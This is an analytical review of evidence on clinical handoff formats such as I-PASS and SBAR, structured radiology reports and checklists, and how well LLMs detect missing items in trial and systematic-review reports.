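|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |

That is one fewer preventable injury for about every 70 children admitted. Some later accounts confuse the two main results. Harvard Medical School, for instance, calls the 30% a fall in medical errors, but errors fell by 23%.

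Non-preventable injuries, in the last row, barely changed. They should have fallen too if staff had grown tired of reporting or if the later patients had been less ill. This check can't rule out the effect of another safety project in the same months, which would also have reduced only the preventable injuries.

Errors didn't fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, and AHRQ notes that one site had more errors afterwards. These results don't show that the programme worked better at some hospitals than at others, though they don't rule it out. By a rough calculation, if all nine hospitals had been the same size and had the same true fall in errors, about four would still have missed significance by chance, and at least one would have recorded an increase in about one in seven such studies.

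The rates of medication errors, procedure-related errors, falls and hospital infections didn't change, so the improvement came from other kinds of error. A programme about communication is unlikely to affect falls or infections, but the lack of change in medication errors is more surprising, since a night doctor who doesn't know about an allergy can easily prescribe the wrong drug. I-PASS has no separate slot for medicines, which may be part of the reason.

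In the 32-hospital study, major and minor adverse events together fell by 47%. In the earlier nine-hospital study, preventable and non-preventable adverse events together fell from 7.7 to 6.1 per 100 admissions, or about 21%. It is odd that the effect was about twice as large in the later hospitals, which had less support and were more varied. The two figures may not be comparable, because the later one comes from error surveillance reports and includes minor events. If the clinicians who supplied those reports lost interest over the three years, the count would also have fallen even if patients were injured just as often.

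### The randomised trials of I-PASS

Two randomised trials have tested I-PASS, both in intensive care. Parent, LaGrone and colleagues published one in 2018, and Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues published the other, from paediatric units in Argentina, in 2021.

Both used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts with its ordinary handoffs and the researchers draw lots to decide when each one switches to the new programme, so in any given month some units have switched and others haven't. If care is improving everywhere, as it was during Matching Michigan, the units still waiting will improve too, and the researchers won't credit the programme with that part of the change. Neither Starmer's nine hospitals nor the later 32 had a waiting group.

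According to AHRQ, neither trial found a statistically significant effect on clinical outcomes. AHRQ gives two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. The outside studies tended to use insensitive measures, such as length of stay or preventable deaths, which depend on many things besides the handoff. The outside teams also may have left out parts of the bundle, such as the teamwork training.

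The calculation for the German trial supports the argument about insensitive measures, but that argument may not apply to the Argentine trial. McCarthy and colleagues list total preventable adverse events among the outcomes that the randomised handoff trials measured. Nearly the same measure fell by 30% in the nine-hospital study. The Argentine paper's title describes an "adverse event reduction programme", so that trial presumably used the measure. If so, a trial with a suitable outcome and a stronger design than the nine-hospital study failed to reproduce its result. The trial may still have been too small, or staff may not have taken to the programme, since AHRQ cites it for resistance to change.

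A hospital that introduces only a form and a poster, without teamwork training, can't expect the result that nine hospitals got from workshops, role play and observation by senior doctors.

### Why AHRQ rates I-PASS above SBAR

AHRQ rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for I-PASS and low for SBAR. It based these ratings on two systematic reviews of SBAR and 13 original studies of handoffs within a single hospital unit, published since 2013. Four of the original studies were randomised, and the other nine were before-and-after studies. Ten of the 13 were about I-PASS or its precursor.

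Before-and-after studies start at "low" under AHRQ's method, because so much else can change between the two periods. The reviewers then raised I-PASS by one step. They gave four grounds:

- the programme has a theory of how it should work
- similar measures have helped in other fields, such as air travel
- the studies examined the setting in which each hospital used the programme
- the studies reported how the hospitals introduced it

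These four grounds make a benefit plausible and give reason to trust that another hospital could copy the programme, but none of them is a measurement of harm. The comparison with air travel suits equipment checks better than shift handoffs, and most of the grounds apply to SBAR too. AHRQ prefers I-PASS mainly because there are large studies of it at many hospitals, but almost all of those studies come from the people who developed it.

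The results could be true despite the developers' involvement. People who invent a programme usually run it best, and the blinded review on the first two wards was a serious safeguard. But AHRQ itself notes that studies in other settings, with designs better able to show cause, more often found no clinical benefit. On this evidence, a "moderate" rating seems generous for the bundle and would be too high for the mnemonic alone.

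McCarthy and colleagues also changed their wording between AHRQ's report and the journal abstract. In the report, they conclude that I-PASS "probably" improves patients' outcomes and that SBAR "may". In the abstract, they write that both probably improve safety, but they still give SBAR the lower rating. The report's wording fits the evidence better. Müller and colleagues were also inconsistent, calling the evidence for SBAR "moderate" in their abstract and "low" in their discussion.

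The studies of the two formats also involved different staff, which matters to a hospital choosing between them. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the evidence on I-PASS comes only from doctors and the evidence on SBAR mostly from nurses, and nobody has established that results for one group hold for the other. Almost all of the studies took place in teaching hospitals.

### Did the fuller handoffs prevent the injuries?

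Few studies of SBAR have checked whether it changed how staff communicate. None of the 11 studies in the review by Müller and colleagues measured this. Ten of the studies that Lo and colleagues gathered reported clinical outcomes, but none of the ten checked whether staff followed the format or communicated more clearly. If deaths fall after SBAR training in such a study, researchers can't tell whether staff used SBAR well, badly or not at all.

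The I-PASS team measured both the completeness of handoffs and injuries to patients in the nine hospitals. Handoffs became more complete and then injuries fell, as they would have to if the format works as intended. But the hospitals introduced every part of the bundle at the same time. Senior doctors who had started to watch handoffs may also have started to notice sick patients sooner, and residents who had taken a teamwork course may have been quicker to call for help. Either would prevent injuries without any change in what the handoff contained.

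The earlier formula, *c* × *o* × *r*, gives a rough idea of how much of the 30% fall in injuries in the nine hospitals fuller handoffs could explain. The highest published estimate of *c*, the share of injuries in which poor communication was decisive, is two-thirds. At that value, *o* × *r*, the share of those injuries that the template prevents by preventing omissions, must be about 45% to produce the 30% fall. This could happen if, for instance, omissions caused two-thirds of those injuries and I-PASS prevented two-thirds of the omissions. At the lowest estimate of *c*, 15%, the formula gives a fall of at most 15%, even if I-PASS prevented every communication failure. The true *c* may be higher for preventable injuries than for injuries in general, which would make the result easier to explain.

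The 32-hospital result is harder to reconcile with the formula. Incomplete spoken handoffs fell from 80% to 34%, a 58% reduction, and incomplete written ones fell from 90% to 26%, a 71% reduction. If those reductions are used as values of *r*, omitted I-PASS elements would have to have caused between 66% and 82% of all adverse events to account for a 47% fall. Yet the highest estimate for communication failures of every kind, at handoffs or elsewhere, is about 67%. The calculation is crude because an incomplete handoff may lack one element or four, but it suggests that fuller handoffs explain only part of the fall, and that the rest came from other parts of the programme, other changes at the hospitals or a drop in reporting.

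Researchers could learn more by comparing sites, because if fuller handoffs prevent errors, errors should fall most where residents added the most elements. In the two-ward study, according to AHRQ, written handoffs improved far more on the ward with a computerised tool than on the other. But the two wards together had only about 30 preventable injuries, too few to compare one ward with the other. Nine hospitals with more than 400 preventable injuries between them would allow a better comparison, although the sites that add the most elements may also be the best run.

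The cleanest test would give every ward the workshops, observation and feedback, but only some wards the I-PASS form. The other wards could use a dummy checklist, as in the German trial. To detect a 30% fall in preventable adverse events from the level in the nine hospitals, researchers would need about 3,200 admissions in each group, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If the form reduced these events by only 10%, they would need about 32,000 in each group.

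## Do templates push out information they do not name?

Critics of templates expect clinicians who fill in a form to leave out more of the facts that the form doesn't list. The evidence that this happens is thin and mostly indirect, because researchers who compare templates with free text usually score only the items on the template.

The earlier calculation helps to define what they would have to score instead. The facts at risk are those in *M*, the facts that matter, but not in *T*, the facts on the template. In set notation this is *M* \ *T*. If *X*₀ is the text a clinician would write freely, and *X*₁ is the text the same clinician writes with the template, the template has displaced information when

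|*X*₁ ∩ (*M* \ *T*)| < |*X*₀ ∩ (*M* \ *T*)|

In the earlier example, four facts mattered but were not named in the template (*M* \ *T*). Suppose one doctor had written both texts, including all four facts in the free text and none in the templated one. Completeness against the template would have risen from 75% to 100%, while completeness against what matters would have fallen from 83% to 67%. To detect this, a researcher needs the same cases written up both ways, and someone has to decide what mattered in each case without looking at the template.

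### What doctors say without a template

The Geneva simulation met half of these conditions. Huber and colleagues had a panel's list of essential content for each of eight cases, and 177 handoffs of those cases by 30 doctors. But none of the doctors used a template, so the study did not test whether templates push out information they do not name. It gives only a baseline for spoken handoffs without a template, which had 51.9% completeness and 37.2% relevance.

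The low relevance suggests that the night doctor would lose little if a form pushed out only what wasn't on the panel's list. It is less clear that a form would be that selective. The doctors took 12 minutes on average for six patients, and those who took longer conveyed more of the essential content. What they said was also more relevant, so the extra time wasn't just padding. Some of this pattern comes from two extreme cases, a doctor who covered three patients in six minutes and another who talked for half an hour.

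The more experienced doctors were no better at choosing what to convey. Supervisors had worked 6.5 years longer than residents on average, but they conveyed 50.6% of the essential content, compared with 53.3% for residents.

A count of filled slots can also be a poor measure of how much information a handoff conveys. In the panel's list, 72% of the content falls under "patient summary". Suppose that 25 facts matter for one patient, in roughly the same proportions: 18 in the summary, four actions, two contingencies and one grade of severity. A doctor who gives only one fact from the summary but everything else fills all four slots and conveys 8 of the 25 facts (32%). A doctor who omits only the severity would get a lower score from an auditor who counts slots, with three filled, despite conveying 24 facts (96%).

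Compulsory slots can also lead people to add inessential information when there is nothing essential to put in them. For two of the eight cases, the panel listed neither a severity nor a contingency plan: a patient with fever and low sodium, and a patient who had received a beta-blocker and a diabetes drug by mistake. The panel thought close monitoring was enough for the second patient, but more than a third of the doctors suggested a move to intermediate care if the patient got worse.

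The panel may have been wrong to leave such things out. Huber and colleagues note that the panel drew up its list in discussion, without playing through the whole night shift, and they recommend teaching doctors to state severity explicitly. The panel's omissions are therefore weaker evidence against compulsory slots than they first appear.

A template slot also doesn't supply the information that belongs in it. One simulated patient had a rash that looked like a drug allergy, and none of the doctors thought to stop the ibuprofen. An action list would have prompted them for an action, but they would still have had to think of stopping the ibuprofen.

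### Dictated reports and menus

Radiology allows a better comparison, because different doctors can report the same scan in different formats. Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, asked 34 residents to report 25 brain MRI scans of patients with suspected stroke. They all dictated their reports the first time. Four months later, 16 dictated again and 18 used commercial software in which they picked topics and standard phrases from menus. Johnson, a neuroradiologist, graded the reports out of 100.

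| Average score | Residents who dictated twice | Residents who switched to menus |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.8, then 71.7 | 68.7, then 54.3 |
| Accuracy | 91.4, then 92.4 | 91.5, then 88.7 |

Residents who switched to the software lost about 18 points of completeness and 4 of accuracy compared with those who kept dictating. This is not good evidence that templates push out information they do not name, because the software did name the lost content. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*, the menus included every feature on which Johnson graded the reports. The residents had also watched a video of her reading each scan, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the findings and seem to have lost them while writing.

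This may be because residents saw the software's phrases for a topic only when they clicked on it, so a topic they never opened left no empty line. Software of this kind has a fixed vocabulary but lacks the visible blanks that make a checklist useful.

Of the 18 residents who used the software, eight answered a survey and seven of these made negative comments, including that it was slow and didn't let them report what they wanted to. Johnson's grades can't confirm the second complaint, because they covered only features in the menus. She could presumably also tell from the wording which reports came from the software. But Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) quotes her as saying that the team had expected the opposite result, so bias against the software seems unlikely.

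Other templates did much better on the content they name. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, structured ultrasound reports scored 72.4% for completeness and free-text reports 20.5%. *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations* gives 94.4% and 45.6%. The raters probably used the template's items as their standard, in which case free text was bound to do worse. But a gain of about 50 points in one setting and a loss of 18 in another suggest that the design of the form matters a great deal. A systematic review, *Structured reporting in radiology*, lists one study in which prefilled reports alone changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time, and another that concluded that carefully constructed reports can help reduce errors.

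### Unexpected findings

A scan for a broken cheekbone may also show a tumour. A narrow checklist probably does the most harm to the reporting of incidental findings like this, because it wasn't designed to cover them.

In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach*, Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012) studied a checklist for CT scans of the face that they introduced at two residency programmes. They counted how often senior doctors had to add an important injury or incidental finding that a resident had missed. At the programme that required the checklist, the share of scans with a miss rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. Half of the 18 residents surveyed said the checklist hindered their search.

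The other programme only recommended the checklist, and its residents used it for 2.7% of scans. Misses rose there too, from 16.5% to 20.6%, so some of the rise at the first programme probably had another cause. By a rough calculation, the first programme's rise was 7 percentage points larger than the second's, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 16, so the difference could be due to chance. The results also don't separate findings that the checklist named from those it didn't. Residents struggling with an unfamiliar form could have missed more of both.

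In *Efficacy of a Checklist-Style Structured Radiology Reporting Template in Reducing Resident Misses* (Lin, Powell and Kagetsu, 2014), three of the same researchers tested a different checklist, compulsory for CT scans of the neck, and got a result in the other direction. Residents missed 17.6% of the urgent findings without the checklist and 11.9% with it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

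A template may even help with incidental findings if it lists organs instead of suspected diseases. *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* compared 43 structured reports of abdominal CT scans with 149 in free text. The structured reports were much more likely to include comments on the spleen, the adrenal glands, and the bones and soft tissues (odds ratios 8.1 to 9.3). A radiologist who has to write something about the adrenals will probably look at them, and may then notice an unsuspected mass. In effect, listing the organ moves the finding from *M* \ *T* into *T*. But some comments may say only that the organ looks normal, so the comparison doesn't show that radiologists found more disease.

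*Errors in oncology CT* (Gormly, Brown and Agarwal, 2024) looked at 134 cancer scans whose reports contained errors, nearly all of them missed lesions. Radiologists had used a template for 92 of the reports, and the study found no significant link between templates and error rates. Since the reports all came from a database of errors, they can't show how often template users got everything right. Of the missed lesions, 68% were in places where the patient's type of cancer typically spreads. A well-designed template would probably list most of those places, so a narrow list is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses.

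The closest thing to a direct test is a study from Basel, *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018). It used brain scans of 60 patients with newly diagnosed tumours, for which other radiologists had already written free-text reports. Bink, an experienced neuroradiologist, reported the scans again with a template of 17 tumour items and four others. Twelve of the 17 tumour items were missing from some of the free-text reports. For example, 30% of the free-text reports did not mention whether the tumour involved an area that controls a function such as movement or speech.

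The structured reports had gaps too. Bink missed a benign tumour about 4.5 millimetres wide and a small stroke, and she recorded no increased blood flow in a tumour where the free-text report had described some. The template had lines for all of these, so it did not push them out by failing to name them. Tumour texture is a better example of information being pushed out, because it had no line on the template and the free-text reports described it more clearly.

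This is only one feature, but Bink and colleagues' method was poorly suited to finding others. They classified each item as "congruent", "partially congruent", "incongruent" or "not mentioned in free-style report". They had no category for things that the free-text report mentioned and the template left out, except for tumour locations, which they counted as incongruent. Bink also worked without clinical information about the patients, which the first radiologists presumably had, and this may explain some of her misses.

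### Attention, time and reasoning

A template could displace information by drawing the clinician's attention to its fields, by using up time, or by splitting a chain of reasoning into separate entries. Researchers have measured attention and time in radiology, but the concern about reasoning is based on argument.

The evidence on attention comes from an eye-tracking experiment in Aachen, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025). Eight medical students and residents reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in separate sessions, typing free text in the first and filling in a template in the second. The template covered heart enlargement, congestion, fluid around the lungs, opacities (cloudy areas) and collapsed lung tissue. With the template, the readers' gaze clustered on the middle and lower parts of the lungs,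 where those findings usually show. They tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs.

The readers also had instructions to report the listed findings when they wrote in free text, so the list alone can't explain the change. The format may have caused it, but the readers were also seeing the X-rays for the second time, and some may have remembered them. The pattern comes from coloured maps of where the readers looked. Each map has its own colour scale, so it is hard to say how much less attention the unlisted areas got.

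The readers were about as accurate with the template as without it, but Khoobi and colleagues scored only the listed findings. The experiment therefore shows that a template may narrow attention, but not whether this made anyone miss an unlisted finding, such as a broken rib. In a third session, the readers used a template that an AI system had already filled in. This made them more accurate on the listed findings, but their eye movements did not differ significantly from those with the empty template.

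The time a template takes varies widely. The next table gives results from Khoobi and colleagues, from *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations*, and from two other sources. *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality* covers scans of the leg arteries, and Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times* covers MRI scans for a compressed spinal cord.

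| Examination | Free text | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck ultrasound | 107 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Bedside chest X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds |
| CT scan of the leg arteries | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Spinal MRI, from end of scan to first report | 54 minutes | 47 minutes |

For the spinal scans, residents were faster with the template and still detected compression as often as before. Ultrasound reports took 70 seconds longer but were much fuller. A radiologist can usually spare 70 seconds, but the Geneva doctors took two minutes per patient at a shift change, and another 70 seconds would add more than half to that.

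In the nine-hospital I-PASS study, researchers scored only the elements the template names, so the study can't show whether residents left out other information to make room for them.

A clinician who works on a form may also look away from the patient or the image. Francis (2019), in *Structured reporting*, warns that radiologists who spend less time looking at the image may miss more. In Aachen, the template mainly reduced the time spent looking at the report, from 11.4 to 4.8 seconds per X-ray. Khoobi and colleagues contrast this with a small study by Harris and colleagues, in which radiologists using a template worked more slowly and looked away from brain scans more. Harris's radiologists dictated their free-text reports, so they could keep looking at the scan, whereas those in Aachen had to type. A spoken handoff is more like dictation, so a form on a screen may draw clinicians' attention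 away.

Part of the speed in Aachen may have come from the template's default entries. Every line was prefilled with "none" or "normal", so a reader who skipped a line reported a negative finding instead of leaving a visible blank. Francis describes radiologists who leave in preloaded phrases such as "no gallstones" for patients who no longer have a gallbladder. In such cases the template adds a false or meaningless statement under an item it names, and a check for missing items would not detect it.

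The argument about reasoning is that separate entries lose the links between facts, as with Mrs Haller's antibiotic and her low potassium. Radiologists disagree about how much this matters. *Structured reporting: a fusion reactor hungry for fuel* argues that it may make sense for the doctor who ordered a chest X-ray to reconstruct how the radiologist reached the diagnosis, since the doctor may want to look at the image personally. For a CT scan with hundreds of images, it considers this rather pointless.

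That is reasonable for a doctor who only needs the result, but less so for a night doctor, who takes over before the outcome is clear and may have to revise the day team's reasoning. To test the argument, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same facts, one group as a connected account and the other as separate entries, and compare what each group does when the patient gets worse.

### Space for comments

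A free-comment field lets writers record the links and exceptions that the slots leave out. In practice, the hospital in Aachen uses a template with free-text sections for findings such as air around the lung or problems with bones and soft tissue. Khoobi and colleagues left these sections out of the version they tested and acknowledge that this may explain some of the gain in speed. The omission may also have narrowed the readers' attention more than the template would in practice.

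Cancer pathologists use a similar combination called a synoptic report, which has required data elements, such as the type and size of the tumour, and a field for comments. Researchers could test for displacement by comparing what pathologists wrote in the comments with what they used to write in free text. *The role of structured reporting and structured operation planning in functional endoscopic sinus surgery* cites work in which structured pathology reports led to better management and outcomes for patients. Even if correct, that finding doesn't rule out displacement, because the benefit of the required elements could outweigh the loss of some unlisted ones.

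### Changing I-PASS for the emergency department

Hospitals can also change the list. Emergency doctors at Oregon Health & Science University considered replacing SBAR with I-PASS for their handoffs between shifts. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues asked staff in four focus groups what they would need to change, then surveyed residents and senior doctors (*Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, 2016).

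Heilman and colleagues found that the main item missing from I-PASS was the patient's expected disposition, meaning where the patient will go next, such as home or to a ward. I-PASS came from children's wards, where patients have already been admitted. In an emergency department, the next team's work depends on the disposition, so the researchers put it at the start of the patient summary. This kind of gap is easy to find, because every emergency patient has a disposition and any doctor who has worked in an emergency department would notice if it were missing.

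Staff also shortened the patient summary to a brief account of care in the department, without the full hospital course. They moved the receiver's synthesis to the end of the whole handoff, with one or two sentences per patient, because they feared that a synthesis after every patient would take too long. Time was a constant worry in the focus groups, and it evidently shaped the template before anyone used it.

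Most participants liked the adapted version, and one called I-PASS "less artificial" than other formats. Some did not want a mnemonic at all, and one preferred to "just tell about the patient", which is close to what the theoretical critics of templates recommend. However, the Geneva doctors did this and left out nearly half of the essential content.

Heilman and colleagues did not test the new version on real handoffs, so it isn't known whether doctors now mention the disposition more often or what they leave out to make room for it. The synthesis also comes late, so a receiver who has just heard about a dozen patients may no longer remember what was unclear about the first one, and a synthesis of a sentence or two leaves little room to ask.

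## Can software tell whether a required item has been reported?

Software can usually recognise a required item that is in a text, but it often fails to detect a missing one, which is what journals and hospitals most want it to do. Automation could save them time. The expert who checked manuscripts for *BMJ Open* needed 87 minutes for eight items. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM can go through the whole PRISMA checklist in under five minutes for at most 60 cents.

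### How a checker works

Building and testing such a checker takes four steps:

1. Split the checklist into questions. One item often contains several. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, worked with the CONSORT checklist for abstracts. For one set of abstracts they turned the item on blinding into three questions, about the participants, the people who delivered the treatment and the people who collected the data.
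2. Find the passage that answers each question. Recent LLMs can take in a whole paper at once, so they do this and the next step together. The program first has to extract the text from a PDF, though, and may lose tables and figures on the way. This matters for items such as participant flow, which authors often report in a diagram.
3. Label each item as met, partly met, unmet or not applicable. Suppose a trial report contains only the sentence "We allocated patients using envelopes." The item on allocation concealment is partly met, because the reader doesn't learn whether the envelopes were sealed or whether recruiters could open them early.
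4. Compare the labels with those of human raters. Usually two people rate each paper independently, and they discuss disagreements or ask a third person to decide.

Many studies simplify the third step. Laï-king and Paroubek, for example, had human ratings that separated "inadequately reported" from "not reported", but merged the two so that every question had a yes-or-no answer.

### Why accuracy misleads

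Suppose that human raters and a program each label 100 required items, and that the raters find 20 of them missing. The numbers are invented:

| | Program: missing | Program: reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: missing | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Raters: reported | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The usual measures are then:

- accuracy, the share of all labels that match the raters': (6 + 76) / 100 = 82%
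- precision on missing items, the share of the program's "missing" labels that are right: 6 / 10 = 60%
- recall on missing items, the share of missing items that the program finds: 6 / 20 = 30%
- F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low: 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.40
- Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond what chance would produce: (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

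The 0.74 in the last line is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Both labels would be "reported" 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and "missing" 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

An accuracy of 82% is only two percentage points higher than that of a program that labels every item "reported" without reading the paper. Such a program would have zero recall on missing items and a kappa of zero, but its accuracy would rise as papers became more complete. F1 can also mislead if it is calculated for the wrong class. The program in the table, for example, has an F1 of 0.89 on reported items. Researchers therefore often give the macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes.

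Human raters disagree too, which limits how well any program can score against them. For the depression-prevention abstracts that Laï-king and Paroubek used, the raters' kappa was 1.00 for whether the abstract gave a trial registration number, but only 0.49 for how researchers had allocated participants and 0.38 for the description of the trial design. So a program that disagrees with the raters about trial design isn't necessarily wrong.

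### CONSORT: good at presence, poor at absence

He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 LLMs on 150 trial reports from 83 journals. Ten methodologists had rated the reports on the 37 sub-items of the 2010 CONSORT checklist, giving 5,550 labels: 3,868 compliant, 847 non-compliant (missing or inadequate) and 835 not applicable.

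The best F1 on compliant items was 0.887. On non-compliant items, GPT-5 mini had the best F1, at 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.6%, but labelling every item compliant would have given an accuracy of 69.7%.

He and colleagues also report a kappa of about 0.28 and a macro-F1 of 0.634 for the best models, but these figures are inconsistent with their other results. Even a model with the best published score in each class would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.62, and an accuracy of 80.6% on these labels would give a kappa of at least 0.36. They may have averaged over items or papers instead of pooling all the labels. The scores for the separate classes are safer to rely on, and they are also poor.

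The prompt may have made the models more lenient. It instructed each model to act as a rigorous expert and check the list item by item, but to output only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item the model skipped counted as compliant. With 37 sub-items in one prompt, some "compliant" labels may be oversights. Requiring a quotation for every compliant item would have made these oversights visible.

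One of two recurring errors was that models took a description of how the team generated the random sequence as evidence that the team had concealed it. CONSORT has separate items for the two because recruiters may be able to see the list even if it is perfectly random. Allocation concealment was also among the items that papers most often reported badly, and 62% of papers did not comply with it.

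In the second, models labelled items "not applicable" when the paper didn't mention them. This happened with changes to the trial's methods, interim analyses and the reason the trial ended. He and colleagues count silence on these points as a reporting failure, because readers can't tell whether nothing happened or the authors left it out. The rule is sensible, but the checklist item on interim analyses begins "When applicable", and the prompt didn't explain how to treat silence on these items. Whether an item applies depends on what happened in the trial, and the paper may not include that information.

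Laï-king and Paroubek tested older models, from 2024 or earlier, but their study shows how easily the threshold moves. They used 139 abstracts and asked one question at a time. One abstract described its participants as children of parents with a history of depression, and the question was whether it mentioned the eligibility criteria. The human raters had answered yes. Mixtral-8x22B answered no with one or three worked examples in the prompt, and yes with five. The model's best overall accuracy was 85%, and it did best mainly on questions where nearly all the abstracts had the same answer. Most of the errors that Laï-king and Paroubek examined came from misunderstanding the question, and they think more precise definitions would help.

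Different models also apply different thresholds to the same papers. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three LLMs the same prompt and the same 20 trial reports from immunology journals. The models awarded one point for a fully reported sub-item and half a point for a partly reported one. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal that required at least 90% would accept five of the 20 papers if it used ChatGPT-4o and none if it used either of the others. Agreement between pairs of models on single sub-items, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

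The three models agreed almost completely on whether a report gave the scientific background and objectives. They disagreed most on whether it gave the reason the trial ended, and next most on whether it described how similar the treatments looked to people who were supposed to be blinded. These two sub-items often don't apply, and Tsybulnik and colleagues scored inapplicable sub-items as zero, so the models may have disagreed as much about whether the sub-items applied as about whether they were reported. No human rated the 20 reports, so we can't tell which model was most accurate.

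All three studies used the 2010 CONSORT checklist or the one for abstracts. Tsybulnik and colleagues chose older trials to avoid the 2025 version. The three studies' results can't be applied to the items that CONSORT 2025 added, such as how the analysis handled missing data. The expanded checklist for CONSORT 2025 might suit software better than the older lists, because a program could look for each of its elements separately.

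### PRISMA, item by item

Kataoka and colleagues tested ten LLMs on systematic reviews that human raters had already scored against the 53 items of PRISMA 2020 and its checklist for abstracts. Average accuracy was about 79% when the prompt included the checklist and 45% when the models had only the manuscript. The checklist's file format made no difference.

They then compared the models on ten reviews from emergency medicine. GPT-4o recognised 97% of the reported items (sensitivity) but detected only 34% of the missing ones (specificity). GPT-5 recognised 77% of the reported items and detected 86% of the missing ones. GPT-4o also gave the most lenient scores in the study by Tsybulnik and colleagues and was one of the worst at finding non-compliant items in the study by He and colleagues, so its leniency is unlikely to be the result of one particular prompt.

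The most detailed results come from one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews from rehabilitation journals. It recognised 95.1% of the reported items and detected 49.3% of the missing ones. By a rough calculation from these rates, the average review lacked about 20 of the 53 items. The model would flag 11 items as missing, about ten of them correctly, and would overlook the other ten missing items. If GPT-5's rates held for the same reviews, it would find about 17 of the 20 but would also wrongly flag about eight reported items.

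These averages hide large differences between items:

| PRISMA item | Missing items detected | Reported items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the evidence (22) | 75 of 77 | 42 of 43 |
| Availability of data (27) | 25 of 29 | 36 of 91 |
| Amendments to the protocol (24c) | 58 of 62 | 8 of 58 |
| Full search strategy (7) | 39 of 58 | 29 of 62 |
| Outcomes for which data were sought (10a) | 0 of 68 | 52 of 52 |
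| How results were tabulated or displayed (13c) | 0 of 92 | 28 of 28 |

Certainty of the evidence is probably easy to check because most teams that assess it use a named system with its own vocabulary, so a model can look for those terms. Items 10a and 13c are harder because every review has outcomes and nearly every review has tables, so a model can nearly always find something that looks like an answer. But item 10a also requires authors to state whether they sought all the results that fitted each outcome. A human rater who finds the outcomes but not that statement may well mark the item as unmet, while the model passes it. Qwen3-Max missed every absence the raters had found on 14 of the 53 items, although some of those items had only a handful of absences.

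For protocol amendments, the model did the opposite, missing 50 of the 58 reviews in which the raters considered the item reported. It would be surprising if nearly half of all reviews described changes to their protocol, so the raters may have accepted less explicit reporting than the model did.

Other LLMs have also overrated PRISMA adherence. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, compared four LLMs with human experts. All four scored systematic reviews higher than the experts did, by 23 to 30 percentage points on average. The models' scores also did not correlate strongly with the experts', so they did not reliably rank the reviews in the same order.

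Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* that the first author and the other reviewers agreed on 89.6% of PRISMA judgements. The ten emergency medicine reviews came from this dataset, and the best model matched the final human labels on 82.8% of items. That is not far below the human agreement rate, but part of the human disagreement was concentrated in hard items. Agreement was lowest, at 63.4%, on the item covering how authors decided which studies belonged in each synthesis.

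### SBAR and the question of what is required

Checking handoffs is a different problem, because what a complete handoff contains depends on the patient. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a checker for SBAR notes. Hospitals don't publish such notes, so an OpenAI model wrote 5,000 synthetic ones, with labels showing which items each note needed and which were missing or under-specified.

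| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen, an LLM that had only a prompt | 0.408 |
| Word counts with a simple statistical model | 0.711 |
| BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on the notes | 0.745 |
| System that first predicts whether each item is required | 0.791 |

The best system's first step addresses the same confusion that He and colleagues found with "not applicable". An empty slot is an omission only if the patient's case calls for an entry. In Geneva, for instance, the senior doctors considered a contingency plan necessary for only five of the eight cases. If every handoff left that slot empty, a checker that flagged all empty slots would raise eight alarms, three of them false. Clinicians who get many false alarms will probably stop reading the alarms. A checker that first determines whether the patient needs a plan could avoid those three.

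The extra step also creates a new way to fail, because the system won't flag a missing item if it wrongly predicts that the item isn't required. Apartsin and Aperstein report that BioClinicalBERT found 76% of the missing items that mattered for safety, but they give no such figure for the two-step system, so it's unclear whether that system misses more of them despite its higher F1. Neither system can flag a missing fact if the scheme has no item for it, such as Mrs Haller's refusal of a breathing tube.

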